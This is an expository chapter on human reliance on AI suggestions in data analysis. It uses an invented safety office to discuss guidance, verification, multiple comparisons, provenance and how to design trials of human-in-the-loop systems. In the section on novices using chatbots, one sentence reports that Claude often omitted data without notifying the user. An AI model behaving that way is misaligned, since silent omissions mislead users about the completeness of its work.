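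*Appropriate reliance* means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In an invented example, an AI system suggests a category for each of 100 incident reports, and 80 of the suggestions are right. A safety officer responds to them as follows.

| | System right (80 reports) | System wrong (20 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer accepts | 76 (right result) | 12 (wrong result, *over-reliance*) |
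| Officer rejects | 4 (wrong result, *under-reliance*) | 8, all corrected (right result) |

The officer ends up with 76 + 8 = 84 right categories, compared with 80 for accepting everything. The gain of four comes from correcting eight errors and overturning four right answers. To correct an error, the officer has to know the right answer as well as notice the mistake. An officer who spotted the same eight errors but corrected only three would finish with 79, one fewer than by accepting everything.

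*Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era* (Fekete, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *trust*, an attitude towards a system's dependability, from *reliance*, which is acting on its outputs. More of either can make the result worse, even when the system is usually right. If a friendlier design persuaded the officer to accept everything, the officer would regain the four right answers they had rejected but lose their eight corrections. The amount of reliance is also a poor measure of its quality. The officer in the table accepts 88 suggestions. A colleague who also accepts 88, of which 70 are right and 18 wrong, and corrects the other two errors gets only 72 categories right. Designers should therefore try to help users tell right outputs from wrong ones, and should not count a rise in trust as a success in itself.

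People adjust their reliance when they see a system fail, but perhaps not very precisely. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 adults in the United States an AI tool that attempted ten diagrams and got one, three or five of them wrong, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for chances to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The complexity of the failed diagrams made no significant difference to the bids.

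The bids fell by six cents, much less than the tool's success rate implied. At the success rate in the demonstration, a chance to use the tool would have been worth $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five, a drop of 20 cents. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have expected to do worse than the demonstration. An officer who knows roughly how often a system fails still would not know which of today's 100 suggestions to reject.

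There is evidence from real work that people can sometimes avoid following a model's mistaken advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which calls need an investigation and see a statistical model's risk score for each case. For a time, a technical fault made the software display wrong scores for some cases, so the study could compare the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

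This is valuable evidence because the workers were experienced and the decisions were real. But nobody assigned the faulty scores at random, and a decision that agrees with the corrected score may still be wrong for the child. The workers also had information besides the score, including what the caller had told them. An officer who sees only a probability has no such basis for disagreeing with it, so the safety office should always show the original report too.

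### Guidance and where it comes from

*Guidance* is help from the system when a user does not know how to continue an analysis. *Amending the Characterization of Guidance in Visual Analytics* (Ceneda, Gschwandtner and colleagues, 2017) stresses that the system makes suggestions and the user decides. The paper compares guidance to help from a mentor who does not know the solution to a student's problem but can suggest ways to approach it.

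They describe three degrees of guidance. *Orienting* uses visual cues, such as an outline around the harbour depot's bar in a chart. *Directing* offers options, such as three charts that the officer could open next. *Prescribing* changes the analysis directly, for instance by splitting the chart by reporting form. Prescribing leaves the decision to the user only if the system announces the change and lets the user undo it.

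Someone who is stuck may struggle to judge a suggestion on its merits and judge its source instead. *Guidance Source Matters* (Narechania, Endert and Sinha, 2025) tested whether the source of guidance makes a difference when its quality stays the same. The 87 participants, mostly university students, received 33 columns of data about a company's online customers. They had to choose 5 to 15 columns that helped to explain sales revenue and then make charts for a manager's report. The researchers considered 14 of the 33 columns relevant.

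Four of the five groups could ask for up to ten suggestions, one at a time. These always came from a list of seven relevant and three irrelevant columns, in random order. One group read that the suggestions came from an AI model, another from a well-regarded human expert, and another from a group of analysts in their own organisation. The fourth group received no information about the source, and the fifth received no suggestions. Each group had only 17 or 18 people.

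| Median | No guidance | Source not given | AI | Expert | Group of analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columns chosen | 6 | 10.5 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Suggestions requested | – | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Minutes before the first request | – | 0.45 | 2.81 | 2.19 | 0.28 |
| Regret about relying on guidance (1 to 7) | – | 3.5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

People who received guidance from an unnamed source chose significantly more columns than people who received none. People who believed the guidance came from an AI or an expert chose significantly more than those who believed it came from a group of analysts. The AI group reported the most regret, although the suggestions it received were as good as those given to the other groups.

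Narechania and colleagues also conclude that people checked the AI's suggestions most, but much of the difference seems to come from the number of suggestions people requested. After receiving suggestions, the AI group's interactions with the suggested columns rose by a median of 31, compared with 14 in the expert group and 12.5 in the analyst group. These figures count interactions with all the suggested columns, and the AI group asked for more suggestions. Dividing each figure by the median number of requests, which is a crude adjustment, gives about six interactions per suggestion for the AI, five for the expert and four for the analysts. An interaction may also mean that someone was selecting a column for the report rather than checking it.

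The experiment did not test whether guidance led to appropriate reliance. Choosing more columns is an improvement only if they are relevant, and the reported results do not show how often people rejected the three irrelevant suggestions. The office should still label its guidance truthfully, because people react to the label. A reason beside each suggestion, such as "the failure rate differs between the old and new forms", would probably be more useful than the label, and several participants complained that their suggestions came without reasons.

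### Making an output easier to check

Fekete and colleagues use the term *verification cost* for the time and effort a person needs to assess an output. A person who cannot spend that time and effort has to accept or reject the output largely on trust. Explanations do not always reduce verification cost, because users can misread them. Two recent experiments tested displays that show the evidence behind an AI system's answer more visually.

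#### VizCopilot

*VizCopilot* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) deals with chatbots that search a company's files and emails before answering a question. Such a chatbot can write a plausible summary of the wrong material, so VizCopilot adds a map of the whole collection beside the chat. The map divides the files by topic into rectangles, shows each file as a dot, and highlights the files the chatbot used. A user who asks about marketing and sees no highlights under "AI Companion Marketing" knows that something is missing. The user can then drag a group of files into the chat to make the chatbot use them.

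Fourteen people who had used Microsoft's workplace chatbot tried VizCopilot on about 10,000 items invented for a fictional company. They first used an ordinary chat window for 15 to 20 minutes, then VizCopilot for about as long. Some repeated or rephrased their questions when they had only the chat, to see whether the answers stayed the same. Most followed a more orderly routine once they had the map, reading the answer, looking at the highlighted files and adjusting the selection.

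Several employees in the collection had the same name, and the chatbot combined them into one person. Ten of the 14 participants noticed this when they looked at the files. This is encouraging because the retrieved files all seemed relevant and the error was in how the chatbot combined them. But Lee and colleagues give no corresponding figure for chat alone, and everyone used VizCopilot second, after practising similar tasks. The study was qualitative and did not measure how often people accepted right and wrong answers.

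Participants said that seeing the sources increased their trust and confidence, which is good only if the answers were reliable. They were also less likely to check an answer when their question seemed simple, although that impression was often wrong. For example, "Who is Liam Johnson?" looks simple, but it was one of the questions that triggered the error with names. In the safety office, a similar map could show that a chatbot's summary of hoist faults used no tick-box forms, but the officer would have to look at the map even when the summary seemed fine.

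#### An augmented-reality view and a flat map

Placing information closer to what it describes does not always make it easier to check. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared two displays in an augmented-reality headset, which adds computer images to the wearer's view of a room. One display was a flat map of a building, and the other was an "X-ray" view that showed objects behind the walls at their real size and position. The researchers expected the X-ray view to help people judge the AI's suggestions, because they would not have to translate a map into the space around them.

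The 32 participants stood in a two-storey building and had 20 seconds to choose which of four coffee machines would give them coffee soonest. Walking took one second per metre and each person in the queue added 15 seconds, so the nearest machine was often not the best. The best choice scored 1 point, the worst scored 0 and the other two scored 0.5. With each display, each participant made eight choices without AI and eight with suggestions from a simulated AI. In each set of eight, the AI suggested the best machine five times, a middling one twice and the worst once, so its suggestions scored 0.75 on average.

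| | Flat map | X-ray view |
|---|---|---|
| Median score without AI | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Median score with AI | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Over-reliance per eight choices (average) | 0.72 | 1.41 |
| Under-reliance per eight choices (average) | 0.84 | 1.63 |

When people used the AI with the X-ray view, they scored below 0.75, the score they would have got by following every suggestion. When they used the AI with the map, they scored well above 0.75, but no better than they did without the AI. Participants reported similar confidence in all four conditions, so the low scores with the X-ray view could not have been detected from their confidence.

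Liu and colleagues conclude that the main fault with the X-ray view was over-reliance. They point out that people accepted bad suggestions more often than a random chooser would (0.75 times in eight), but rejected suggestions in favour of something worse much less often than a random chooser would (4.25 times). The second comparison is not very informative, because a random chooser rejects three-quarters of all suggestions. Compared with the map, the X-ray view roughly doubled both kinds of error. The scores are better evidence of over-reliance, because people using the X-ray view scored lower when the AI gave a bad suggestion than when they had no AI.

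The interviews help to explain the result. With the map, 22 of the 32 participants preferred to make their own choice before looking at the AI's, whereas many started from the AI's suggestion when they used the X-ray view. In that view, a machine just behind a wall looked close even if the route to it was long, and overlapping figures made the queues hard to count. Some participants also found the suggestion more convincing because it appeared as a realistic object in the building.

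The X-ray view's one advantage was that participants made fewer mistakes than with the map when they had to point to the machine they had chosen. A maintenance team might therefore choose which hoist to inspect from a map or list, then switch to an augmented-reality view to find it. The experiment involved young people, a simulated AI and a tight time limit, so the exact figures won't apply to other settings. It is still good evidence that designers should test whether people can check a suggestion on a new display before relying on the display's realism.

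### Novices who ask a chatbot for charts

VizCopilot's users could compare an answer with its sources, but someone who asks a chatbot to analyse data may have only a chart it drew. *Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 people with no training in data analysis or design and no experience with charting software. Each used ChatGPT for three tasks with data about films or cars, such as showing a film investor which genres perform better. They could continue until they were satisfied, and then wrote down three to five findings per task.

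The 60 sessions produced 178 charts. Three of the researchers judged 22 charts unusable and another 20 barely usable, and ChatGPT did not identify any of these 42 as faulty. Yet the participants rated their confidence in its output at 3.73 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 3.93. Many trusted ChatGPT because it seemed to follow their instructions or the charts looked clear. The researchers found only three attempts to check the data or calculations. Even when participants noticed a problem, they often could not fix it, and 11 of 16 attempts to make a cluttered chart clearer failed.

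Participants wrote down 11 factually wrong findings. Ten came from charts with design problems, and none were copied from ChatGPT's own statements. At three to five findings per task, the 60 sessions would have produced between 180 and 300 findings, so about 4% to 6% were wrong, far below the share of charts that were bad. But a factually correct finding can still mislead. Two participants received almost identical line charts of film budgets and revenue that showed opposite trends, because ChatGPT had used yearly averages for one and yearly totals for the other.

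The safety office could easily have the same problem. Suppose it lost an average of six hours to each of 10 equipment failures last year, and an average of four hours to each of 20 failures this year. The average has fallen by a third, but the total has risen from 60 hours to 80. An officer who asks a chatbot whether the situation is improving could receive a chart of either figure. The chart should therefore be labelled as an average or a total, and the office could add both figures to the on-screen panel that its AI agents cannot change.

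Giving ChatGPT more detailed instructions did not reliably prevent flawed charts. In 23 sessions, people left most decisions to ChatGPT, and in the other 37 they specified or questioned more of them. The number of design flaws per chart did not differ clearly between the two groups, but all the unusable charts came from the sessions with more user involvement. Some participants had asked for things that could not work, such as a different colour for each of 700 items, and ChatGPT often tried to comply. The comparison cannot show that involvement caused the unusable charts, because the researchers did not assign people to the groups, and people who make more decisions probably also attempt harder charts.

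Better models will reduce some of these faults. When the researchers gave the 60 opening requests to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they judged none of the resulting charts unusable, compared with four from ChatGPT. Design flaws averaged 0.72 for Gemini, 1.05 for Claude and 2.47 for ChatGPT. But Claude often left out data without notifying the user, which is harder to notice than a cluttered chart. No participants worked with Gemini or Claude, so the comparison doesn't show how people would have used their charts.

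### Seeing a pattern that is not there

A user can also reach a false conclusion from a correct chart. Suppose the safety office's 20 depots all have the same underlying rate of equipment failure. An officer compares each depot with that rate and treats a difference as real if chance alone would produce one that large at most 5% of the time. Each depot then has a 5% chance of a false alarm, which averages to one false alarm across the 20. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

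Statisticians call this the *multiple comparisons problem*. Interactive displays can make it worse because a user can make a new comparison with every click and may remember only the ones that looked interesting. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) gives the example of Eve, a researcher exploring census data. She looks at the numbers of men and women, then at how many people earn more than $50,000, and links the charts so that selecting an income group shows how many men and women are in it. After more exploration, she runs a statistical test on a difference she has noticed. She has run only one test, but every earlier chart also counts as a comparison, even if it showed nothing striking, because a striking result there would have caught her attention too.

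In an experiment by Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), published in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, 28 moderately experienced analysts explored data with an interactive tool and reported the findings they considered reliable. More than 60% of these findings were false. The researchers could check every finding because the data were samples from an artificial population whose true patterns they knew. This description of the experiment comes from Hullman and Gelman (2021), *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories of graphical inference*.

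The 60% figure may not hold in ordinary work, because the proportion of false findings depends on how many real patterns there are to find. In an invented example, an analyst makes 100 comparisons, notices 80% of the real patterns and sees a pattern in 5% of the comparisons where there is none. If ten patterns are real, the analyst reports eight true findings and 4.5 false ones on average, so 36% are false. If only three are real, 67% are false, although the analyst is just as careful. An office that searches widely with little idea of what to expect should therefore be especially suspicious of what it finds.

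Some researchers, but not all, regard each look at a chart as a statistical test. Hullman and Gelman note that this comparison implies that people who seem to be exploring are often doing a rough form of confirmation, and that it might suggest analysts should pay attention only to very large patterns. That would be a poor rule for an officer looking for questions to investigate, since a false lead may waste only a few minutes. The danger is treating the lead as an answer. Pu and Kay (2018), in *The garden of forking paths in visualization*, recall that Tukey, who had urged analysts to explore their data, called it "destructively foolish" to treat exploratory findings as confirmed.

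### Counting comparisons and confirming findings

The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 depots, the officer would accept a difference only if chance would produce one at least that large at most 0.25% of the time. The chance of any false alarm then falls from 64% to just under 5%. The office can instead keep its usual 5% threshold and require each finding to appear again in data the officer has not seen. The chance that a particular false pattern passes both tests is 0.05 × 0.05, also 0.25%.

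These methods also make the office miss more real differences. Suppose one depot does have a higher failure rate, and a single test at the usual threshold would detect the difference 80% of the time. The table compares the methods in this case, using standard approximations. A difference counts as detected only if it passes every test the method requires.

| Method | Chance of any false alarm, if all 20 depots are the same | Chance of detecting the real difference |
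|---|---|---|
| Usual threshold, no correction | 64% | 80% |
| Threshold divided by 20 | 5% | 41% |
| Half the data to explore, half to confirm | 5% | 26% |
| All the data to explore, then as much new data to confirm | 5% | 64% |

Splitting the existing data is the worst option here, because each test has only half the reports. Waiting for new reports is much better, but it delays the decision. New data may also differ from the old for other reasons, such as a change of reporting form. The stricter threshold gives an immediate answer, but the office would need nearly twice as many reports to bring the chance of detection back to 80%.

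Confirmation is practical because nobody needs to know how many charts the officer looked at. The office counts only the findings it takes to the second test. If there are three, it divides the threshold for that test by three. The officer can use the new data for this only once, as with the reports set aside for testing a model.

Tests are hard to count when software chooses the charts. *VizRec* (2018) considers systems that search for interesting charts and recommend them. A system that tries enough charts will eventually find something interesting even in random data. Standard corrections assume that someone fixed the list of tests before seeing the data, but such a system chooses what to try next based on what it has already found. *VizRec* therefore divides the threshold by the number of charts the system could have tried, including those it did not. With 1,000 possible charts, the threshold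 falls to 0.005%, and the chance of detecting the real difference in the example falls to about 10%. *VizRec* also points out that an analyst does not have enough data to set aside a fresh sample for every possible test. The office can preserve more of its chance of detecting real differences by restricting the search in advance, for example to equipment failures at each depot.

In the 2018 experiment, Zgraggen and colleagues found that an analysis that accounted for all the visual comparisons, including those that led to no finding, could achieve results similar to an analysis that used a separate set of data. This suggests that an office with little data can count comparisons instead of using a separate set. But counting is harder in an ordinary office than in an experiment, where researchers can take great care to reconstruct what participants compared. A single chart with 20 bars allows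 190 comparisons between pairs of bars, and a record of mouse clicks cannot show which of them the officer made.

Analysts can avoid some of this difficulty by writing down their questions first. Narechania and colleagues registered five hypotheses before running their experiment on guidance, and used a stricter threshold when comparing pairs of sources. Their result about regret was not among the five, so it needs confirmation more than the result about the number of columns does. An officer could record "hoist failures have risen since the new contractor took over" before opening the charts, and treat anything else they notice as a lead.

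*Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (2023) supports asking people what they expect before they see the data. This takes little effort, and an officer who has predicted no difference between depots may look more critically at a tall bar for one of them. Predicting could also make the officer overlook a surprising but real pattern, so the display should not hide results that contradict the prediction.

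The other measure is to show uncertainty in the chart. In *Odds and Insights*, Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) gave people a task with many comparisons and paid them for their decisions in a way that rewarded more caution as the number of comparisons grew. They found that displays of uncertainty can improve decisions and lead to fewer false discoveries than making no correction. However, making no correction is an easy standard to beat, and an interval beside each bar does not by itself account for the number of bars. The office should therefore use intervals with a count or a second test.

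### Uneven exploration and provenance

A user may also miss a pattern, or exaggerate one, by looking mostly at one part of the data. In an invented example, the harbour depot files 12% of all reports, but 60 of the 100 reports an officer opened this week came from there. The officer will probably find more problems at the harbour than elsewhere, partly because they looked there more. Their notes might make it look like the worst depot even if another has a higher failure rate.

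Emily Wall and her colleagues have studied whether showing people their own behaviour reduces errors of judgement. In *Left, Right, and Gender* (2021), participants used a scatterplot to choose a committee of ten fictional politicians. Some saw colours on the points they had already examined, and some saw a summary that compared the politicians they had examined with the whole set. Either display could reveal that a participant had looked mainly at members of one party. The results were inconclusive on whether the displays made choices less biased. There was mixed evidence that the displays, particularly the summary, made people more aware of possible bias. Narechania and colleagues list other studies of such displays.

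Uneven exploration can be justified. The officer who investigated the harbour's March figures had good reason to read mostly harbour reports. The system should therefore show the imbalance and let the officer decide whether it matters. For example, it could display "60 of 100 opened reports are from the harbour, which files 12% of all reports" when the officer begins to write a comparison of depots. An officer who only wanted to explain the harbour's figures could ignore this message, but one who was ranking the depots would need to read a random sample of each depot's reports.

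To produce such a message, the system needs a record of what the officer did. *Provenance* is the record of the data, steps and choices that led to a result. Han, in *Making and Trusting Decisions in Visual Analytics*, argues that every step in an analysis is a decision against some alternative. An officer who zooms in on one depot, for example, has decided not to look at the others. Han recommends showing users the provenance of a system's suggestions so that they can judge those suggestions better. A useful record would include the version of the data and model, the filters, the charts that the officer opened, the AI's suggestions and whether the officer accepted them. It should include charts in which the officer found nothing, because without them nobody can estimate how many comparisons the officer made before reaching a finding.

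A record can help correct errors only if someone uses it. There is a strong case for recording provenance when a colleague has to repeat or audit an analysis, but Wall's results give little reason to expect that people will decide better just because they can see their own history. Long logs are also tedious to read, and officers may explore less freely if they think a manager will use the log to judge their work. The office should say in advance who may read the log and why. A short summary beside each finding would be enough for most readers, with the full log available for an audit.

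Han also recommends that analysts consider the opposite of what they believe, citing research in which people were less influenced by an initial figure after they had thought of arguments against it. An officer who suspects the new contractor could ask what the data should look like if the contractor were not to blame, and check whether failures had also risen at depots that kept the old contractor. This helps with wrong AI suggestions as well as chance patterns. It takes time, though, and Han notes that most steps in an analysis carry little risk because the analyst can easily reverse them. The officer can open another chart without these precautions, but before the office dismisses the contractor, the officer should record how many comparisons led to the finding, look for evidence against it and test it on reports that nobody has used.

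## Testing whether human involvement improves the result

A safety office could adopt every display, control and safeguard described so far and still sort its reports less accurately than its classifier does alone. The office has to run a trial to find out whether involving a person helps, because the officers' opinions would be unreliable, as the participants' opinions were in the 2020 topic-model study.

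### Four conditions

The trial compares four ways of deciding which reports describe an equipment failure:

- *Person alone.* An officer reads each report and decides without the classifier.
- *Model alone.* The classifier decides and nobody checks.
- *Plain display.* An officer sees each report with the classifier's probability beside it, then decides.
- *Full system.* An officer also has the charts, maps, explanations and controls for correcting the model.

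| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Full system and person alone | Does the system help the officer? |
| Full system and model alone | Does the officer add anything to the classifier? |
| Full system and plain display | Do the extra displays and controls add anything to a bare probability? |
| Plain display and model alone | Would a simple check by an officer be worthwhile? |

A person using a model can often easily outperform a person working alone. If the classifier labels 85% of reports correctly, an officer who accepts every suggestion unread will also be correct on 85%, and will seem to have gained a lot from the system. Only the comparison with the model alone shows whether the officer contributed anything. The comparison with a plain display matters because the extra features take money to build and time to learn. In Tam, Kothari and Chen's decision-tree experiments, nobody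 built trees without visual analytics, so the experiments could not show how much the displays contributed.

Officers who use the full system may also correct the classifier, which makes the comparison with the model alone harder to interpret. If they label 100 reports, for example, the full system might do better only because its classifier had more training data. To prevent this, the office can give the model-alone condition 100 extra labels on randomly chosen reports. It should also run the officers' corrected classifier by itself on the test reports. If that does as well as the officers using the full system, their corrections were useful but their checking of individual reports was not.

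The users, data and tasks in the trial should all differ from those used in the design. An officer who helped design the system knows where to look and wants it to succeed. Designers also tend to adjust a display until it shows the patterns in the data they have, so a trial on the harbour depot's March reports would show only that the system can reveal a problem everybody already knows about. If the designers choose the tasks, they may choose questions that their charts answer well. The office should therefore recruit officers who had no part in the design, use reports filed after it was finished, and ask an outsider to set the tasks. The correct answers should come from mechanics' inspections where possible, because officers who agree with each other can all be wrong.

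### A worked example

Suppose the trial uses 200 separate reports in each condition, so that no officer sees a report twice. These results are invented.

| Condition | Right, out of 200 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 156 | 78% |
| Model alone | 170 | 85% |
| Plain display | 168 | 84% |
| Full system | 172 | 86% |

The full system is 8 points better than the person alone and 1 point better than the model alone. To judge whether these differences could be due to chance, the office calculates a standard error for each one. If two conditions have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, with *n* reports each, the standard error of the difference is

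√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*)

The standard error of the difference between the full system and the model alone is √(0.86 × 0.14/200 + 0.85 × 0.15/200) = 0.035, or about 3.5 points. The 1-point gain therefore has a 95% interval from about −6 to +8 points, so the officer could be making the classifier's results considerably better or considerably worse. The gain over the person alone has a standard error of 3.8 points and an interval from 0.5 to 15.5. The office can conclude that the system probably helps its officers, but not that its officers improve on the classifier. It also cannot conclude that the full system is better than the plain display, because that difference is 2 points with a standard error of 3.6.

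A larger trial would not easily settle the question. The office would need about 19,500 reports in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 1-point gain. Officers would spend nearly 1,000 hours on the full-system condition alone.

Running the classifier on the same 200 reports that the officers judged with the full system would take much less work. Suppose the officers and the classifier disagree on ten of these, and the officers are right about six. The gain is still 1 point, but the standard error falls to 1.6 points because the other 190 reports cannot affect the difference. The office can also read the ten reports to find what information the officers had and the classifier lacked.

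These calculations treat every report as a separate piece of evidence, so they understate the uncertainty. If four officers read 50 reports each, one very good or very careless officer affects a quarter of the results. If the correlation between one officer's results on different reports is only 0.05, and each condition has different officers, the standard error of the 8-point gain is √(1 + 49 × 0.05) = 1.86 times as large, or 7.1 points, and the gain could easily be due to chance. To reduce this problem, the office can use more officers with fewer reports each, or have every officer work in both conditions on different reports, with half of them starting in each, so that differences in skill largely cancel out.

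### Outcomes other than accuracy

Accuracy counts every error equally, so it can hide a large benefit or a large loss. Suppose the classifier's 30 errors on the shared reports are 10 missed failures and 20 false alarms. The officers catch six of the missed failures but add four false alarms. With the costs from the earlier examples (50 for a missed failure, 5 for a wasted trip and 1 for reading a report), the two options cost:

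- Model alone: 10 × 50 + 20 × 5 = 600
- Full system: 4 × 50 + 24 × 5 + 200 × 1 = 520

The officers are worth having, even though they improve accuracy by only 1 point. If they had instead corrected six false alarms and added four new ones, accuracy would still be 86%, but the cost would be 10 × 50 + 18 × 5 + 200 = 790, and it would be better to use the classifier alone.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) recommend measures of this kind, which combine the expected costs of different errors. They note that in work such as radiology or bail decisions, a person who prevents a few disastrous errors may be worth involving even if the AI is cheaper and more accurate on average. They also want researchers to report the time and money spent.

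Severe errors are rare, so they need a separate test. If one report in 500 describes a cracked lifting hook, a trial with 200 reports will probably contain none. The office can add, say, 60 old reports of dangerous faults to each condition and count those results separately. Even if officers catch all 60, the true rate of missed faults could still be as high as 5%.

Reading time affects safety as well as wages. One officer would need about 62 working days to read all 10,000 reports, and the last one may describe a dangerous hoist. The trial should therefore record how long it takes to alert a mechanic to a serious fault. A slightly less accurate method may be safer if it finds the fault on the first day.

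Another outcome to measure is whether people can contest a decision. A worker whose report the system dismissed needs somebody who can find the record, check the reasons and reverse the decision. To test this, the office could take 20 reports that the system wrongly dismissed and 20 that it rightly dismissed, and have a colleague object to every one. It would record how many wrong decisions the officers reverse, how many right ones they keep, and how long they take. Both counts are necessary because an officer who gives in to every objection would correct all 20 errors but also reverse all 20 right decisions. The test may also show that the office can handle objections well without an officer reading every report first.

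The trial should also log which suggestions officers accept and reject, because a total score does not show whether they relied on the classifier appropriately.

### How researchers have evaluated these systems

Most evaluations of interactive machine-learning systems are much less demanding than this trial. *A Survey of Human-Centered Evaluations in Human-Centered Machine Learning* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2021) covers 71 experiments published from 2012 to 2020. Half had six participants or fewer. Researchers collected only qualitative evidence, such as interviews and think-aloud comments, in 65% of them, only quantitative data in 9%, and both in 26%. About a third did not report what training participants received. The survey excluded papers that presented only their authors' own examples, without expert feedback. This was the most common reason for exclusion, so the field as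 a whole tested with users less than these figures suggest.

A test with six people can reveal common problems in a design, since a problem that affects one user in four has an 82% chance of appearing at least once. But the same test can show that a system improves results only if the system helps almost everyone. If six officers try both versions and all do better with the full system, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided about 3% of the time. If only five do better, chance would produce a result at least that one-sided about 22% of the time.

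Sperrle and colleagues found few direct comparisons between alternatives. In one, 12 people each used two of three methods for building a classifier to find documents. ATMSeer lets people control an automated search for models. Its designers said they could not easily find a fair system to compare it with, so they studied how people used it instead. Designers can avoid this difficulty by comparing their system with a plain display, which they can make by switching off the system's new features.

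The survey also describes a good way to judge results that have no single right answer. In three studies by El-Assady, who also worked on the survey, and her colleagues, experts refined topic models with different interactive systems. Independent raters then judged the quality of the refined and unrefined models without knowing which was which. The safety office could do the same with written explanations of why a depot's failures rose, some produced with the full system and some without it.

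#### What 52 papers measured

*VIS4ML* is research on visualisation that helps people build, understand and improve machine-learning models. In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) audited 52 VIS4ML papers. To be included, a paper had to present an interactive visualisation, explain how people could use it to change part of a machine-learning process, state its design goals and include some kind of evaluation. Each paper should therefore have had an improvement to measure.

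| What the paper contained | Papers, out of 52 |
|---|---|
| A case-style evaluation | 52 |
| An action that somebody actually took because of what they saw | 27 |
| A description or measurement of an action's effect | 19 |
| A measurement of users' performance | 8 |

A case-style evaluation describes someone using the system and what they notice. The user may be a real expert or an invented character. In 27 papers, the evaluation included an action that someone took. An expert took at least one such action in 15 of these papers, and in the other 12 the researchers took the action in an example they had designed. Another 15 papers described only actions that someone could take, and ten described no actions.

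Even the 19 papers that reported an effect mostly did so by comparing a model before and after a change. In one example, an expert adds a component to a neural network and retrains it, and the error falls by 9%. This shows that the change improved the model, but not that the visualisation was necessary, because the expert might have made the same change after looking at an ordinary table of results. Subramonyam and Hullman call a successful example an existence proof, meaning that the system seemed useful at least once. To show that a system usually helps, researchers would have to study many more cases and compare them with what experts do without the system.

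The audit also shows why the safety office should not test a system on the people and data used to design it. In several papers, researchers asked the same few experts to advise on the design and then to judge its success. Many researchers demonstrated their systems on well-known datasets, including three standard image collections that together appeared in 22 cases. They often validated a system by showing that it revealed patterns others had already found in such data. A system can pass this test because its designers knew what to look for.

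For the audit, Subramonyam and Hullman read five papers together and then divided the 52 between them, so most classifications depended on one reader's judgement. They also sampled the eligible papers and did not intend to cover the whole field. These limits could change a few of the counts, but probably not the conclusion that researchers rarely measured users' performance. Zhang's larger review also found few experiments. Newer systems for supervising AI agents have the same gap, as none of the evaluations of OrchVis, HiLSVA and AIMC compared people's work with and without the system.

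#### A claim of "unequivocal evidence"

A larger and newer survey, *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues, 2026), is much more favourable. It classified 184 papers presented at the IEEE VIS conference from 2016 to 2025. Of these, 60.3% reported a concrete action that the system supported, such as changing a setting, editing data or correcting a label. In another 12.5%, users acted outside the system, for example by writing code. A further 12% described only an imagined action, and 15.2% reported none. Xing and colleagues conclude that their work provides "unequivocal evidence" of the merits of visual analytics in machine learning.

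The figures do not support that conclusion because none of the survey's 24 categories for describing papers records whether the model improved. One category records whether somebody acted and whether the system supported the action. An officer who uses the system to double the weight of "Tuesday" after seeing a chance pattern would therefore count in the 60.3%, even though the change made the classifier worse. Because the figure combines harmful and helpful actions, it cannot show a benefit, however many papers the survey includes. Researchers are also more likely to publish an example in which their system worked.

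Xing and colleagues also argue from theory, using Chen and Golan's cost-benefit ratio, that combining statistics and charts should help people search for a good model. They reason that statistics such as an average discard too much information too quickly, while charts keep more of it and require little effort from the viewer. This is plausible, but they do not measure the ratio's benefit or cost for any of the systems. They acknowledge part of this problem by listing as an open research question how to evaluate whether a system that only explains a model improves later results, when any action happens elsewhere and perhaps days afterwards.

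The two surveys selected papers and defined actions differently, so comparing the 60.3% with the earlier audit's 27 papers (52% of its sample) does not show that the field has improved.

The 2026 survey is much better evidence of what people do with these systems than of whether their involvement improves the result. In the surveyed systems, for instance, people most often adjust a model's settings and seldom change its basic design. Only about 15 of the papers describe systems that let users save, restore or manage different runs of a model. Without earlier versions to go back to, researchers cannot easily measure the benefit of human involvement, because it is hard to tell which of a user's changes helped and which did harm.

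### What case studies can do

Subramonyam and Hullman do not object to case studies as exploratory work, in which researchers build something new, see how experts use it and report what they learned. They argue that it may be premature to expect results that generalise in a young field. But they criticise papers for often drawing general conclusions from such work, for example that visual analytics has "achieved great success" with a type of model.

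It makes sense to start with a case study, because a trial with hundreds of reports would waste money if users could not find the button that corrects a label. Researchers also have to find out what a system might be useful for before they can test it. Investigations are especially hard to test in a trial, because a trial needs tasks with known answers, and nobody knew at first why the harbour's figures had collapsed. For work like dividing up the bat's ear, a detailed account of how the researcher reached his result is more informative than a score.

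A case study can also disprove a general claim. If the designers say that any officer can use their system, and two of the three officers in the study cannot, the office can reject the claim without a larger sample.

A successful example is weaker evidence that a system works if researchers had to search hard to find it. Suppose a system is useless, but each dataset has a 10% chance of producing a pattern that looks like a discovery. Researchers who try 20 datasets have an 88% chance of finding at least one apparent success. Subramonyam and Hullman found that papers generally did not explain how researchers chose their examples. They recommend reporting the time and effort spent finding examples, the datasets used, the training users needed, where users became confused, and the model's performance before and after any change. These details would help readers judge a case study without requiring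 researchers to run an experiment.

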